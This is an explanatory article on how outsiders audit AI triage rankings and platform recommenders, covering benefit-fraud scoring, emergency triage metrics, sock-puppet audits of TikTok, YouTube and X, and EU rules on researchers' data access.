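# Auditing AI triage and threat rankings from the outside

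## What triage rankings do and what outsiders can see

Triage is the sorting of cases by urgency when there are too many to handle at once. Emergency nurses triage arriving patients, benefit agencies choose which claims to check, police forces decide which reports to follow up, and computer security teams choose which alarms to investigate first. Many of them now leave part of this work to statistical models and AI systems. Such a system produces a triage ranking, an ordering of cases, people or threats that determines which get attention first. Cases below a certain point in the ranking, called the capacity cutoff, get less attention or none.

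An audit is a systematic check of a system against set criteria. Patients and claimants have good reason to want one, but they and the people who might carry it out for them are mostly outside the audited body, the organisation that builds or runs the system. They seldom see the model and often cannot see the cases. They can learn different things from different parts of the process, depending on which parts they can access, so it helps to separate those parts first.

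### From case to outcome

When a case arrives, a model uses the recorded facts about it to give it a score, and the scores determine the order of the cases. The number of staff limits how far down the ranking they can get. A person then decides whether to follow the ranking or override it. Later events sometimes show whether the case was ranked correctly.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain at three American emergency departments. The model uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and known conditions to predict the probability of critical care, emergency surgery and admission to hospital. Thresholds turn those probabilities into a recommended acuity level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds and may assign a different level. Patients at levels 1 and 2 get priority for immediate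 evaluation, while those at levels 4 and 5 commonly go to a fast track. Patients at level 3 typically wait longer, so an auditor has to learn what happens at each level before treating a low-urgency level as a harm. The model seems to have affected triage even though nurses could disagree with it, since the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4% after the hospitals introduced it. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and some of the paper's authors work for the diagnostics company Danaher.

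France's family benefit offices, the caisses d'allocations familiales or Caf, pay 13.8 million households every month and score each of them monthly. According to Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the score estimates the risk of an overpayment of at least €600 that lasts at least six months. Inspectors work from a list in descending order of score. They also consider other information and plan on-site checks to reduce travel, so a household's rank alone does not determine whether it is checked. In 2024 this kind of targeting led to 166,000 checks, of which 7% ended in a finding of fraud.

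An auditor cannot judge whether 7% is a bad result without knowing what the score is meant to predict. The agency says that these checks look for mistakes in declarations and only sometimes turn up fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, the investigative newsroom's account of its work on earlier versions of the model, describes a system designed to predict fraud. A hit rate of 7% would be low for a fraud detector, but it is the wrong statistic for judging a detector of overpayments.

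Security teams follow the same steps, but faster. Monitoring software raises an alert, such as for a login from an unusual country, and a model scores how likely the alert is to mean a real attack. Analysts then work down the ranked list until their shift ends. If nobody opens an alert that an intruder caused, the team may learn of the intrusion months later or never. The benefit office likewise may not learn what it missed in households it does not check. This problem of missing outcomes limits almost everything an outsider can prove about the bottom of a ranking.

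### Single scores and queues

Many systems score each case alone. In the French model, a household's score depends only on its own file, but its rank also depends on other households' scores. A file with a score of 0.62 might rank 80th one month and 120th the next because other people's circumstances changed. If the office can check 100 files, that household would get a visit in the first month but not in the second. The cutoff also depends on staffing. Caf notes that its offices go further down the list as they carry out more checks, and it expects to shift staff towards these checks as other kinds become obsolete. More households will then come under scrutiny without any change to the model.

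Other systems order the queue itself. They use data on who else is waiting, which beds are free and how long each job will take, so each case's place depends on the others from the start. This design is still less common in emergency care. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Emergency Department Vertical Patient Flow Optimization* notes that most interventions have tried to predict individual patients' needs, though AI could also account for the department's current load.

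An auditor has to know whether a system scores each case on its own or ranks it against others in a queue. If it scores cases on their own, the same case submitted twice should get the same score, and any difference is an audit finding. A system that ranks a queue can put the same case in different positions at different times and still be working correctly, so the result means little unless the auditor also recorded which other cases were waiting.

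### Counting hits and misses

Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports, 50 of them urgent, and can investigate 100. It investigates the top 100 in its ranking, which include 35 of the urgent reports.

Recall is the share of urgent cases that the ranking places above the cutoff (35 of 50, or 70%). Precision is the share of cases above the cutoff that are urgent (35 of 100, or 35%). The 15 urgent reports below the cutoff are examples of under-triage, which means giving a case less urgency than it needed. The 65 non-urgent reports above the cutoff, which took up an investigator's time, are examples of over-triage.

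A precision of 35% is better than it sounds, because with 50 urgent reports and 100 places, even a perfect ranking could only reach 50%. Picking 100 reports at random would find about five urgent ones, so this ranking does seven times as well as chance, which is a respectable figure for an office that has to justify its software.

Now suppose that the reports come from two groups of people.

| | Reports | Urgent | Urgent, in the top 100 | Urgent, missed | Recall |
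|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 700 | 35 | 28 | 7 | 80% |
| Group B | 300 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 47% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 35 | 15 | 70% |

Urgent reports are equally common in both groups, at 5%, so a difference in need cannot explain the gap. The overall recall of 70% in the bottom row of the table does not show this gap. It is an average weighted by the number of urgent reports, so it mostly reflects the good result for group A, which has 35 of the 50. Group B has 30% of the urgent reports but more than half of the missed ones. If recall had been as high for group B as for group A, the ranking would have caught 12 of B's urgent reports instead of 7.

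Real systems produce gaps of this size. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview, the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa describes testing chatbots on abortion law across the United States. Average accuracy was around 78%, but it was 99% in Vermont and 44% in North Dakota.

The choice of denominator can hide errors as much as averaging does. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, studied 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments where nurses, without AI, sorted patients into five levels. A level 3 patient who later needed one of the most critical interventions counted as under-triaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two types of resource, such as a blood test or a scan, counted as over-triaged. By those definitions, the nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%,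 but their recall for critically ill patients was 66%. Most emergency patients are not critically ill, so a ranking can miss a third of those who are and still have a low rate of under-triage over all visits.

### Accuracy, bias and stability

Recall and precision measure accuracy, that is, whether the urgent cases end up near the top. Bias is about who bears the errors. The 1,000-report example shows that a ranking can do well on accuracy and badly on bias. It also shows that precision can be the same for two groups when recall is not. If 80 of the 100 places went to group A and 20 to group B, precision would be 35% for both (28 out of 80 for A and 7 out of 20 for B). The office could truthfully say that an investigation is just as likely to be justified whichever group the report came from, and a critic could say, just as truthfully, that the office misses more than half of B's urgent reports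 and only a fifth of A's.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) recounts a similar dispute, the best known in this field, over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in American criminal justice. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in false positives, people the tool wrongly marked as likely to reoffend. The developer, relying on the same data, replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score stood for the same level of risk in each group. Anyone auditing a ranking for bias should therefore state which measure they will use, and defend it, before looking at the results.

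Stability is a separate property, which a ranking has if a case keeps its place when something irrelevant about it changes. Lighthouse Reports found that the French model that ran from 2014 to 2020 was unstable. One of its inputs was the time since the household last emailed the agency. An email within the past two months lowered the score, a gap of three or four months raised it, and at five months it dropped again. The journalists put the cutoff at roughly 0.6, because 89% of the households that the model flagged had scores at or above that level. They calculated that a household at 0.52 could cross the cutoff just because of when it last emailed. A ranking can have this fault and still have decent recall, and the fault may affect every group equally, so accuracy and bias tests may both miss it.

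### Levels of access

Writers on audits commonly classify access by how much of the system an investigator can examine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines white-box access as access to the model's internals and training data, and grey-box access as access to the running system's logs and settings without those internals. With black-box access, the investigator has only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. Most outsiders who look at a triage ranking have black-box access at best, and how much that lets them see varies widely.

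Query access is the strongest form, in which the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use "black-box access" to mean only this and argue that auditors should never get less, because evidence from it can be attributed to the system itself. In the 1,000-report office, an auditor with query access could file an invented report, change one detail and file it again, but could not learn from this how many of last year's urgent reports the office missed.

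To do that, they need case-by-case records of inputs and outputs. An auditor who had each report's group, rank and eventual outcome could rebuild the whole table above. But even thousands of records can give an unreliable answer if they have been stripped down or anonymised. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage, and found that either change can sharply increase the error in an auditor's estimate of the gap between groups.

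The next lower level of access is aggregate figures. The French agency gave Lighthouse Reports totals for more than 700,000 investigations. In 35% of them the flagged household had to repay money, and in 17% the agency owed the household. The repayment figure is a kind of precision. The journalists could not calculate recall, because the totals cover only households that the agency investigated, and they could not compare error rates between groups without a breakdown by group.

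Sometimes outsiders have only public traces, such as press reports, official answers, court papers and the accounts of people affected. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked Britain's welfare department how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the rates. Four weeks later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to pick claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The two statements are compatible, because a review is not a fraud investigation and the model's picks go through staff. But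 someone who read only the department's reply could easily have concluded that there was no ranking to audit.

For some audits, seeing inside the model helps less than one might expect. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers, each with a known gap between two groups in its average prediction. They then trained auditing programs to estimate the gap with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. Data and computing power improved the estimates more than access to the internals did. But access was decisive when the task was to catch a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. These were toy models with five inputs, and the gap was in their predictions, which an auditor can measure without knowing which cases were really urgent. Still, the experiment suggests that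 an outsider without access to the internals may be able to measure a disparity, but would have more trouble detecting cheating by the audited body.

### Who audits from outside

Cen and Alur distinguish internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third parties, who are neither. The outsiders that matter here are third parties: researchers, journalists, campaign groups and regulators. Vadlamani and colleagues generally assign black-box access to researchers and civil society, and greater access to regulators. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, by contrast, treats an external regulator called in after an incident as the typical black-box investigator. It also defines access by the material the investigator has rather than by the investigator's role, which is the safer way to judge any particular audit.

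The French score has drawn nearly all of them. Campaigners at La Quadrature du Net and Changer de Cap won a ruling in late 2022 that the agency should release the code of its older models. Le Monde and Lighthouse Reports then used such code to work out which kinds of household would score high. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) records that ten more organisations have joined a case before France's highest administrative court, and that the agency published the code of its current model on 15 January 2026 after earlier refusals. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), from the Défenseur des droits, the national rights ombudsman, found that every benefit body it examined had fallen short in telling people about the use of algorithms. Some were late or had not finished, and others disputed that the law applied to them. People who do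 not know a ranking exists are unlikely to complain about their place in it, so an audit that depends on complaints will start late.

These outsiders have fewer ready-made tools than the size of the audit literature suggests. Zaccour and colleagues point out that most audit methods for collecting data were made for systems that people use directly, such as online platforms. A sock puppet, for example, is a fake account that behaves like a user and records what the platform shows it, but a benefit office's ranking has no public page for it to visit.

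## How search engines and recommenders are audited from outside

Sock puppets work on search engines and social media because anyone can open an account and look at the results. The idea comes from field experiments that social scientists use to detect discrimination. In a typical one, researchers answer job advertisements with pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and count how many of each kind get a reply. This is a paired test. Because the two cases differ in one attribute, a consistent difference in the results points to that attribute, and the researchers don't need to know how the employer reached a decision.

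Auditors can also run a paired test on a ranking algorithm. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito et al., 2026) describes one by Wilson and Caliskan, who took identical CVs, changed only the names to suggest a different ethnicity or gender, and ranked them against a job description. They counted a system as biased if it consistently favoured some groups.

### Ways of collecting the evidence

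In their 2014 paper *Auditing Algorithms*, Christian Sandvig and colleagues adapted these experiments to online platforms. They described five designs: the code audit, the user survey, scraping, sock puppets and crowdsourced collection.

In a code audit, the auditor reads the algorithm, as journalists did with the French benefit score. This is harder with a recommender. X has published the source code of its recommendation system, but *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify it without the model's weights and the live data. The paper adds that the patterns auditors look for often emerge from what the system optimises and cannot be found by reading the code.

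In a user survey, auditors ask people what the platform shows them. This captures how people experience a ranking, but few can tell how their results differ from anyone else's. A scraping audit uses a program that repeatedly loads pages or sends queries and saves the results. It needs no cooperation from the platform, but any change in page layout can break it. A sock puppet audit gives the program a user identity and history, so the auditor can test whether the platform treats different users differently. In crowdsourced collection, real users, rather than a program, record what they see.

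Auditors have since begun using data donated by users. In Europe, people can demand a copy of their data from a platform and give it to researchers. Zannettou and colleagues collected data from 347 TikTok users this way and found that following accounts and liking videos made their feeds more uniform. Donated histories show what the platform served to real people over long periods. But volunteers may not resemble other users, and the auditor cannot vary one factor at a time to test its effect.

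Browser extensions record what participants see as they browse. They can also alter the page, for example by reordering a feed for half of the participants, which lets researchers measure how a ranking affects people. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Andreou and colleagues that combined an extension with advertisements the researchers placed themselves. Because the researchers had chosen the targeting, they could check whether Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" explanations matched it.

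### Matching the design to the purpose

Panigutti and colleagues sort audits by purpose instead. They wrote their review for people applying the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. They distinguish four kinds of study:

- Risk-uncovering studies bring an unknown problem to light. Users of Booking.com noticed that the site seemed to inflate low review scores, tested this by submitting different scores, and warned other travellers in their reviews.
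- Reverse-engineering studies find out which inputs drive the ranking. Boeker and Urman ran twin profiles on TikTok and found that following an account influenced recommendations more than any other action they tested.
- Interface studies examine how the design of a page shapes behaviour. Munn and colleagues noted that on YouTube a downvote does not cancel an upvote and that the comments with most engagement rise to the top, which rewards provocation.
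- Risk-measuring studies put a number on a known problem. Hussein and colleagues measured how a user's viewing history affected the amount of misinformation YouTube recommended.

How much evidence an auditor needs depends on the audit's purpose. One well-documented screenshot can prove that a platform recommended a harmful video to a child, but showing that the platform does so often, or more often to children than to adults, requires controls, repeated measurements and a statistical test. Most sock-puppet audits aim to supply these.

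### A sock-puppet audit step by step

In April 2025, Yan and Wu tested whether TikTok shows people with different politics different comments under the same video (*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, 2026).

The researchers first created 25 accounts with stated ages of 22 to 25. Ten were to be trained to lean left and ten to lean right. The other five got no training and served as a control group.

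Training the accounts was harder than expected. In a pilot, the accounts only watched partisan videos, and their recommendations barely became political. Yan and Wu then had each account search by name for five partisan channels, such as MSNBC or Fox News, and watch ten videos from each, every day for three days. They matched the left-wing and right-wing channels by type and roughly by number of followers, so that an effect of popularity would not be mistaken for an effect of politics.

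The researchers then checked whether the training had worked by retrieving the videos that TikTok recommended to each account. They did not play the videos, since that would have trained the account further. An account passed if more than 35% of its recommendations were political and more of those matched its assigned side than the other. Seventeen of the 20 accounts passed, four of them only after extra training. On average, the left-leaning accounts got 45% left-leaning videos and 5% right-leaning ones. The researchers excluded the three accounts that failed, which would probably have made personalisation look weaker than it was. But excluding them limits the finding to users whose politics TikTok has already detected.

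The accounts then opened the comments under 67 videos from politically neutral channels. Yan and Wu had picked videos where at least a quarter of the sampled comments leaned each way, because a comment section with only one side leaves little to personalise. They lost two videos to technical faults. For the other 65, they recorded the first 50 comments each account saw, in order.

Lists collected an hour apart may differ simply because new items have arrived. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems*, had their puppets reach each video within seconds of one another, from the same location. Platforms also keep a history of each puppet's activity. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube from computers in Kyrgyzstan, used each puppet only once so that one run could not affect the next.

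Identical accounts can see different lists even when their requests are perfectly timed, because platforms choose some recommendations at random, test new features on some users, and answer requests from different data centres. Auditors can measure this variation by running twins, which are accounts with the same profile and training, and checking how much their lists differ. Chandio and colleagues ran at least four identical, synchronised crawls for each setting they compared. In the TikTok experiment, the nine left-leaning accounts served as twins of one another, as did the eight right-leaning ones. These methods require auditors to create as many accounts as they need and see the list each one gets, which few triage systems allow.

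### Comparing the lists

The simplest comparison ignores order. Jaccard overlap is the number of items that appear on both lists, divided by the number that appear on at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard overlap of two lists is 1 if they contain the same items and 0 if they share none. Some authors report the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the overlap.

Suppose an auditor records the top 20 search results for several accounts. Twin accounts share 19 of their 20 results. Their two lists contain 21 different items in total, so the overlap is 19/21, or 0.90. Accounts with different political histories share 17 results in half of the pairs and 16 in the other half, giving overlaps of 17/23 and 16/24, which average 0.70.

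Politics can't explain the whole gap between 0.70 and a perfect 1, because the twins have the same politics and still reach only 0.90. That leaves a difference of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 to explain.

That difference could still be due to chance. To check, the auditor can shuffle the group labels among the accounts many times and count how often a random grouping gives a gap at least as large as the real one. Yan and Wu did this 1,000 times. The test needs more than a few accounts, because four accounts can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so even the largest possible gap would come up by chance one time in three. With nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning accounts, there are 24,310 ways to divide them into groups of those sizes.

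Jaccard overlap ignores order, so two accounts that get the same 20 results in opposite orders still have an overlap of 1. Yan and Wu therefore also used the normalised Damerau–Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of edits that turns one list into the other, divided by the length of the list. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces an item, or swaps two neighbours. If one account gets A B C D E and another gets B A C D E, one swap is enough, and the distance is 1/5, or 0.2. If the second account gets E A B C D, it takes two edits (delete E at one end and insert it at the other), so the distance is 0.4.

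This measure weights a swap at the bottom of the list the same as one at the top, where people look most. Yan and Wu addressed this by focusing on the top ten comments, then repeating the analysis with the top 50. In a triage ranking, the important swaps would be those that move a case across the capacity cutoff.

To separate personalisation from noise, they sorted all pairs of accounts from most to least alike and gave each pair a rank. They then compared the mean rank of pairs from different groups, r_B, with that of pairs from the same group, r_W:

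R = (r_B − r_W) / (N(N − 1)/4)

Here N is the number of accounts, and the denominator is the largest possible difference between the two means. R is 1 if every pair from different groups is less alike than every pair from the same group, and close to 0 if belonging to a group makes no difference.

R stayed close to 0 for the choice of comments. The average Jaccard distance was below 0.08 for every video, so all the accounts saw nearly the same comments. For the order of comments, R was close to 0 for the typical video but above 0.25 for more than a quarter of them. If Yan and Wu had measured only Jaccard overlap, they would have reported that TikTok does not personalise comments. It is less clear whether the reordering favours a user's own side, because only five videos were suitable for that test and they gave mixed results.

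### Three recent audits

Two TikTok audits from the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Slovakia show what the method can achieve with either many or few accounts.

For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 TikTok accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, which encountered more than 80,000 videos. Each account had an assigned interest. A language model read each video's description and transcript and decided whether the account should skip it or watch, like and bookmark it. On 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time.

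In one part of the experiment, the researchers trained 32 accounts, eight on each of four polarising topics. Over the next 15 days, the accounts also liked any cooking videos that came up. Those trained on American politics received 5,117 videos on that subject. The flat-earth accounts received 735 on theirs, the vaccine accounts 126, and the climate accounts only six, while cooking videos took over their feeds.

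Pecher and colleagues interpret this as TikTok steering users away from topics prone to misinformation. The puppets' behaviour must be part of the explanation, since they engaged positively with every cooking video they were shown. But the politics accounts also did this, and cooking never rose much above a quarter of their feed. TikTok may have more political videos to offer. The researchers doubt that this explains everything, because hashtags about vaccines are about as popular as those about American politics. Hashtag counts are only a rough guide to supply, however.

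The smaller audit tested compliance with the Digital Services Act, which bans profiling-based advertising to minors. The Act defines an advertisement as something the platform is paid to promote, which excludes posts by influencers whom brands pay directly. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) created pairs of accounts, one minor and one adult, with the same interest. Over ten days, three pairs received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained some kind of advertising.

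A minor interested in fitness may see fitness advertisements simply because they are common on TikTok. The project's methods report, KInIT's *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), explains how the team allowed for this. The team took the share of advertisements that matched an account's interest and subtracted the share on the same topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests. If 50% of the advertisements shown to the fitness account were about fitness, compared with 15% for the others, the profiling effect would be 35 percentage points.

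Solarova and colleagues found no profiling of minors in TikTok's formal advertisements, so the platform was complying with the letter of the law. They did find it in influencer and brand posts, especially unlabelled ones, where it was five to eight times as strong as the profiling of adults in formal advertisements.

That gap is probably too large to be noise, but the audit had only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it could not show how much the feeds of two identical minors would differ. The significance test compared proportions of advertisements, and hundreds of advertisements from a few accounts are weaker evidence than the same number from hundreds of accounts. The model's labels were also imperfect. In a check of 113 videos, one person agreed with the model on the type of advertisement in 90.3% of cases and another in 88.5%. KInIT also ran a fourth pair of accounts,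 interested in politics, but dropped it because its videos were difficult for both the model and the human annotators.

Morosini and colleagues ran a much larger audit, using 1,120 accounts on X controlled by AI agents. They wrote 14 personas based on American census and polling data and assigned 80 accounts to each. GPT-4o played the personas, reading each post and choosing whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the presidential election, to 28 November and logged over 200,000 post views.

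This design separates who a user appears to be from how the user behaves, which earlier audits struggled to do because real 55-year-olds and real 25-year-olds also click on different things. Each persona had 80 accounts, all following the same instructions. Twenty were a baseline, and three further groups of 20 differed from it only in the age, gender or location visible to X. Each comparison works like the job-application experiment, with 20 matched accounts on each side.

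Each account also alternated between X's algorithmic feed and its chronological feed of followed accounts. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed and right-leaning posts 23% more common, while left-leaning posts showed no significant change. The absolute increase in toxic posts was small, from 3.9% of the chronological feed to about 5.4% of the algorithmic feed. The 39% estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 14% to 70%. Because the algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, the comparison measures the effect of switching feeds and cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

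Averaged over all personas, visible age, gender and location made almost no difference. Two of the 18 effects tested looked significant, but neither remained so after correcting for the number of tests. Within personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about 13. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the attributes had no effect. The same change seems to shift the feed one way for some users and the opposite way for others, so the effects cancel out in the average. Morosini and colleagues call this part exploratory, and 20 accounts per group are too few to show reliably which users are affected. The results are still a good reason not to conclude from an average alone that a system doesn't discriminate.

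### Asking users to audit

In the audits above, researchers looked for problems they had chosen in advance. In a participatory audit, the people who use a system help decide what counts as a problem. Rezk and colleagues held three workshops with 21 people, recruited around a university campus, who tried a search engine built for the purpose. The participants compared a ranker that matches keywords with a neural one that also accounts for meaning, and discussed what they wanted from each.

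The participants raised issues that a relevance score does not measure. They asked where the documents came from and wanted a way to report or contest a bad ranking. Some objected that filters on the results page came too late to fix a problem that arose earlier in the process.

The participants did less well at spotting a fault. For the last task, the researchers tampered with the neural ranker's results for "Tylenol", a painkiller. They added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the entry for an unrelated biography, which raised it from 17th place into the top five. Participants at first accepted the list as genuine and began to question the odd result only after repeated prompting. Rezk and colleagues suggest that the ranker's good performance in earlier tasks had made people less critical. That is plausible, but all the groups did the tasks in the same order, so the study cannot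 show whether newcomers would have been more alert. Either way, a lack of user complaints is poor evidence that a ranking is sound.

### What limits these audits

The most obvious weakness of sock puppets is that they don't behave like real users. The agents on X were told to take some action at least once every five posts, while many people scroll for long stretches without interacting with anything. All the accounts were also new, and Pecher and colleagues warn that TikTok may show new accounts a more experimental mix of videos. These problems matter less when an auditor compares puppets with each other, because the puppets share the same unnatural habits. They matter more when an auditor estimates how much toxic or political content ordinary users see.

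Results also depend on seemingly technical settings. Chandio and colleagues investigated why some audits find that YouTube steers people to popular videos while others find that it leads them to fringe ones. They trained puppets on 32 videos, played one more "seed" video, and then followed the recommendations. After allowing for noise, swapping the seed between a popular and an obscure video changed the average views of the recommended videos by 1.5 to 2.9 million, while swapping all 32 training videos changed it by only 0.8 to 1.8 million. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views after the first step and 6.0 million after the tenth, so two auditors could also reach opposite conclusions just by stopping at different points.

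Some shortcuts made no significant difference on YouTube, such as keeping the site's cookies in the browser instead of logging in, or watching a smaller part of each video. But these tests compared only about four crawls per setting, so they could have missed a substantial effect. For example, the 95% interval for the difference between watching half and a quarter of each video ran from −3.5 million to +1.5 million views. An auditor also can't safely assume that such findings hold on other platforms, as the failed pilot on TikTok shows, and should test the settings on the platform in question before relying on them.

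Platforms also try to keep bots out. They demand phone numbers and set puzzles at registration, which prevented KInIT from fully automating account creation. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers usually hide that their accounts are fake, which can bring legal risks. Morosini and colleagues spaced out their agents' actions and gave each account an internet address in its supposed home town, but some accounts were still temporarily locked. They found no sign that some experimental groups lost more accounts than others. This is the most important check, because uneven losses could create a false difference between groups. Pecher and colleagues report that TikTok banned none of their accounts, which is somewhat reassuring, but a platform can also recognise a bot and serve it different content without banning it.

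Findings go out of date as platforms change. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits of the platform and got significantly different results. The researchers had to keep rewriting their code during the study, and the original studies had not published enough detail to copy exactly. Auditors can struggle to tell whether the platform or the method has changed. Several audits from around the 2024 election found that TikTok pushed users towards right-leaning videos, but when Pecher and colleagues trained four accounts equally on both sides, the recommendations leaned clearly to the left. The algorithm or the news may have changed, or the difference may come from how they trained the accounts.

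Official research access could avoid many of these difficulties. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers access to public data, and most provide it through a research API, which lets programs request data directly. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, used one sock puppet on TikTok and one on Instagram to record over 4,000 recommended posts, then looked for the same posts through the official APIs.

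| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended posts available to researchers | about 75% | about 50% |
| Data fields available for those posts | 17% | 42% |

The Instagram figure is out of date because it reflects a rule that gave researchers full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 1,000 and then to 100. The 100-follower threshold would exclude only 2.5% of the posts in the sample. On TikTok, deletion may account for much of the gap. By early March 2025, within two months after collection began, 23% of the recorded videos had been deleted or were otherwise unavailable.

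The missing data fields are a more lasting problem for anyone studying a ranking. Some fields sent to users' browsers have names suggesting that they record warnings, fact-checks or reduced distribution, but the research interfaces omit them. An auditor can therefore retrieve a post without learning whether the platform reduced its distribution.

Political videos were also more likely to disappear in Bekavac and Mayer's TikTok data. At the last check, 54% of them were still online, compared with 79% of the others. A researcher who waited until after the election to download the data would therefore underestimate how much politics TikTok had recommended. The sock puppet saved each video's details when it appeared, so its record included the videos that later disappeared.

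## Legal routes to the evidence

An auditor can collect evidence, as Bekavac and Mayer did with sock puppets, or demand it from the audited body. In the European Union, researchers have a right to some of the data that large platforms hold. In the United States they have no such right, and the main legal question is whether anyone can punish them for collecting data themselves. Lawmakers wrote these rules for websites, so people who audit triage rankings have to rely on older, more general rights.

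### Platform data in the European Union

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. The first, Article 40(12), covers data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Researchers apply to the platform, which decides whether they qualify. They need not belong to a university, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data.

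Article 40(4) covers data that only the platform can see, and only researchers affiliated with a research organisation can use it. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, vets them and then sends the platform a formal demand called a reasoned request. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives as examples of data researchers can request records of what individual users saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, the results of experiments on new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. Sock-puppet audits try to infer much of this from outside.

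The coordinator has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide on an application. The platform then has 15 days to object, either because it has no access to the data or because sharing the data would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. The coordinator rules on the objection within another 15 days. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation, which can take up to 65 working days, though the coordinator may decline to take part. If every stage takes the full time allowed, the process lasts nearly eight months, or longer if the coordinator extends the first stage.

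Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse access here than in most other areas of law. The European Commission specifies that commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusal and should instead affect how the platform provides access. For example, researchers may have to analyse the data on a secure system that prevents copying.

It is too early to tell how well this works. According to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. Many will go to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, because most of the largest platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that it makes the final decision for platforms established there, even if a researcher applies through the coordinator in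 another country.

### Platforms that refused

The route to public data has been open longer and has led to more disputes. Bekavac and Mayer note that platforms reject applications by arguing that the research is not exclusively about "systemic risks" in the EU, the purpose for which the Act grants access. Some platforms also require researchers to submit drafts before publication, which makes an audit less independent.

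In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of the fine to X's treatment of researchers. The Commission found that X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed their applications badly, limited how much data they could get and for how long, and used its terms of service to ban them from collecting data independently. X's claim that the data was confidential was weak, since X sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

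The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X has since promised to process applications faster, provide the data free of charge and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping public data. X has until mid-January 2027 to do this. The Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit its own compliance. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points.

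Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has promised to remove its contractual ban on scraping without granting a right to scrape, so it could still block researchers' programs by technical means. The promise also covers only scraping, so it may not protect researchers who use fake accounts as sock puppets.

TikTok and Meta face similar charges. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (October 2025) announced a preliminary finding that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. The TikTok investigation was still open that December, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Meta has since made binding commitments, but those in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under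 the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (30 November 2026) cover reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions, not research.

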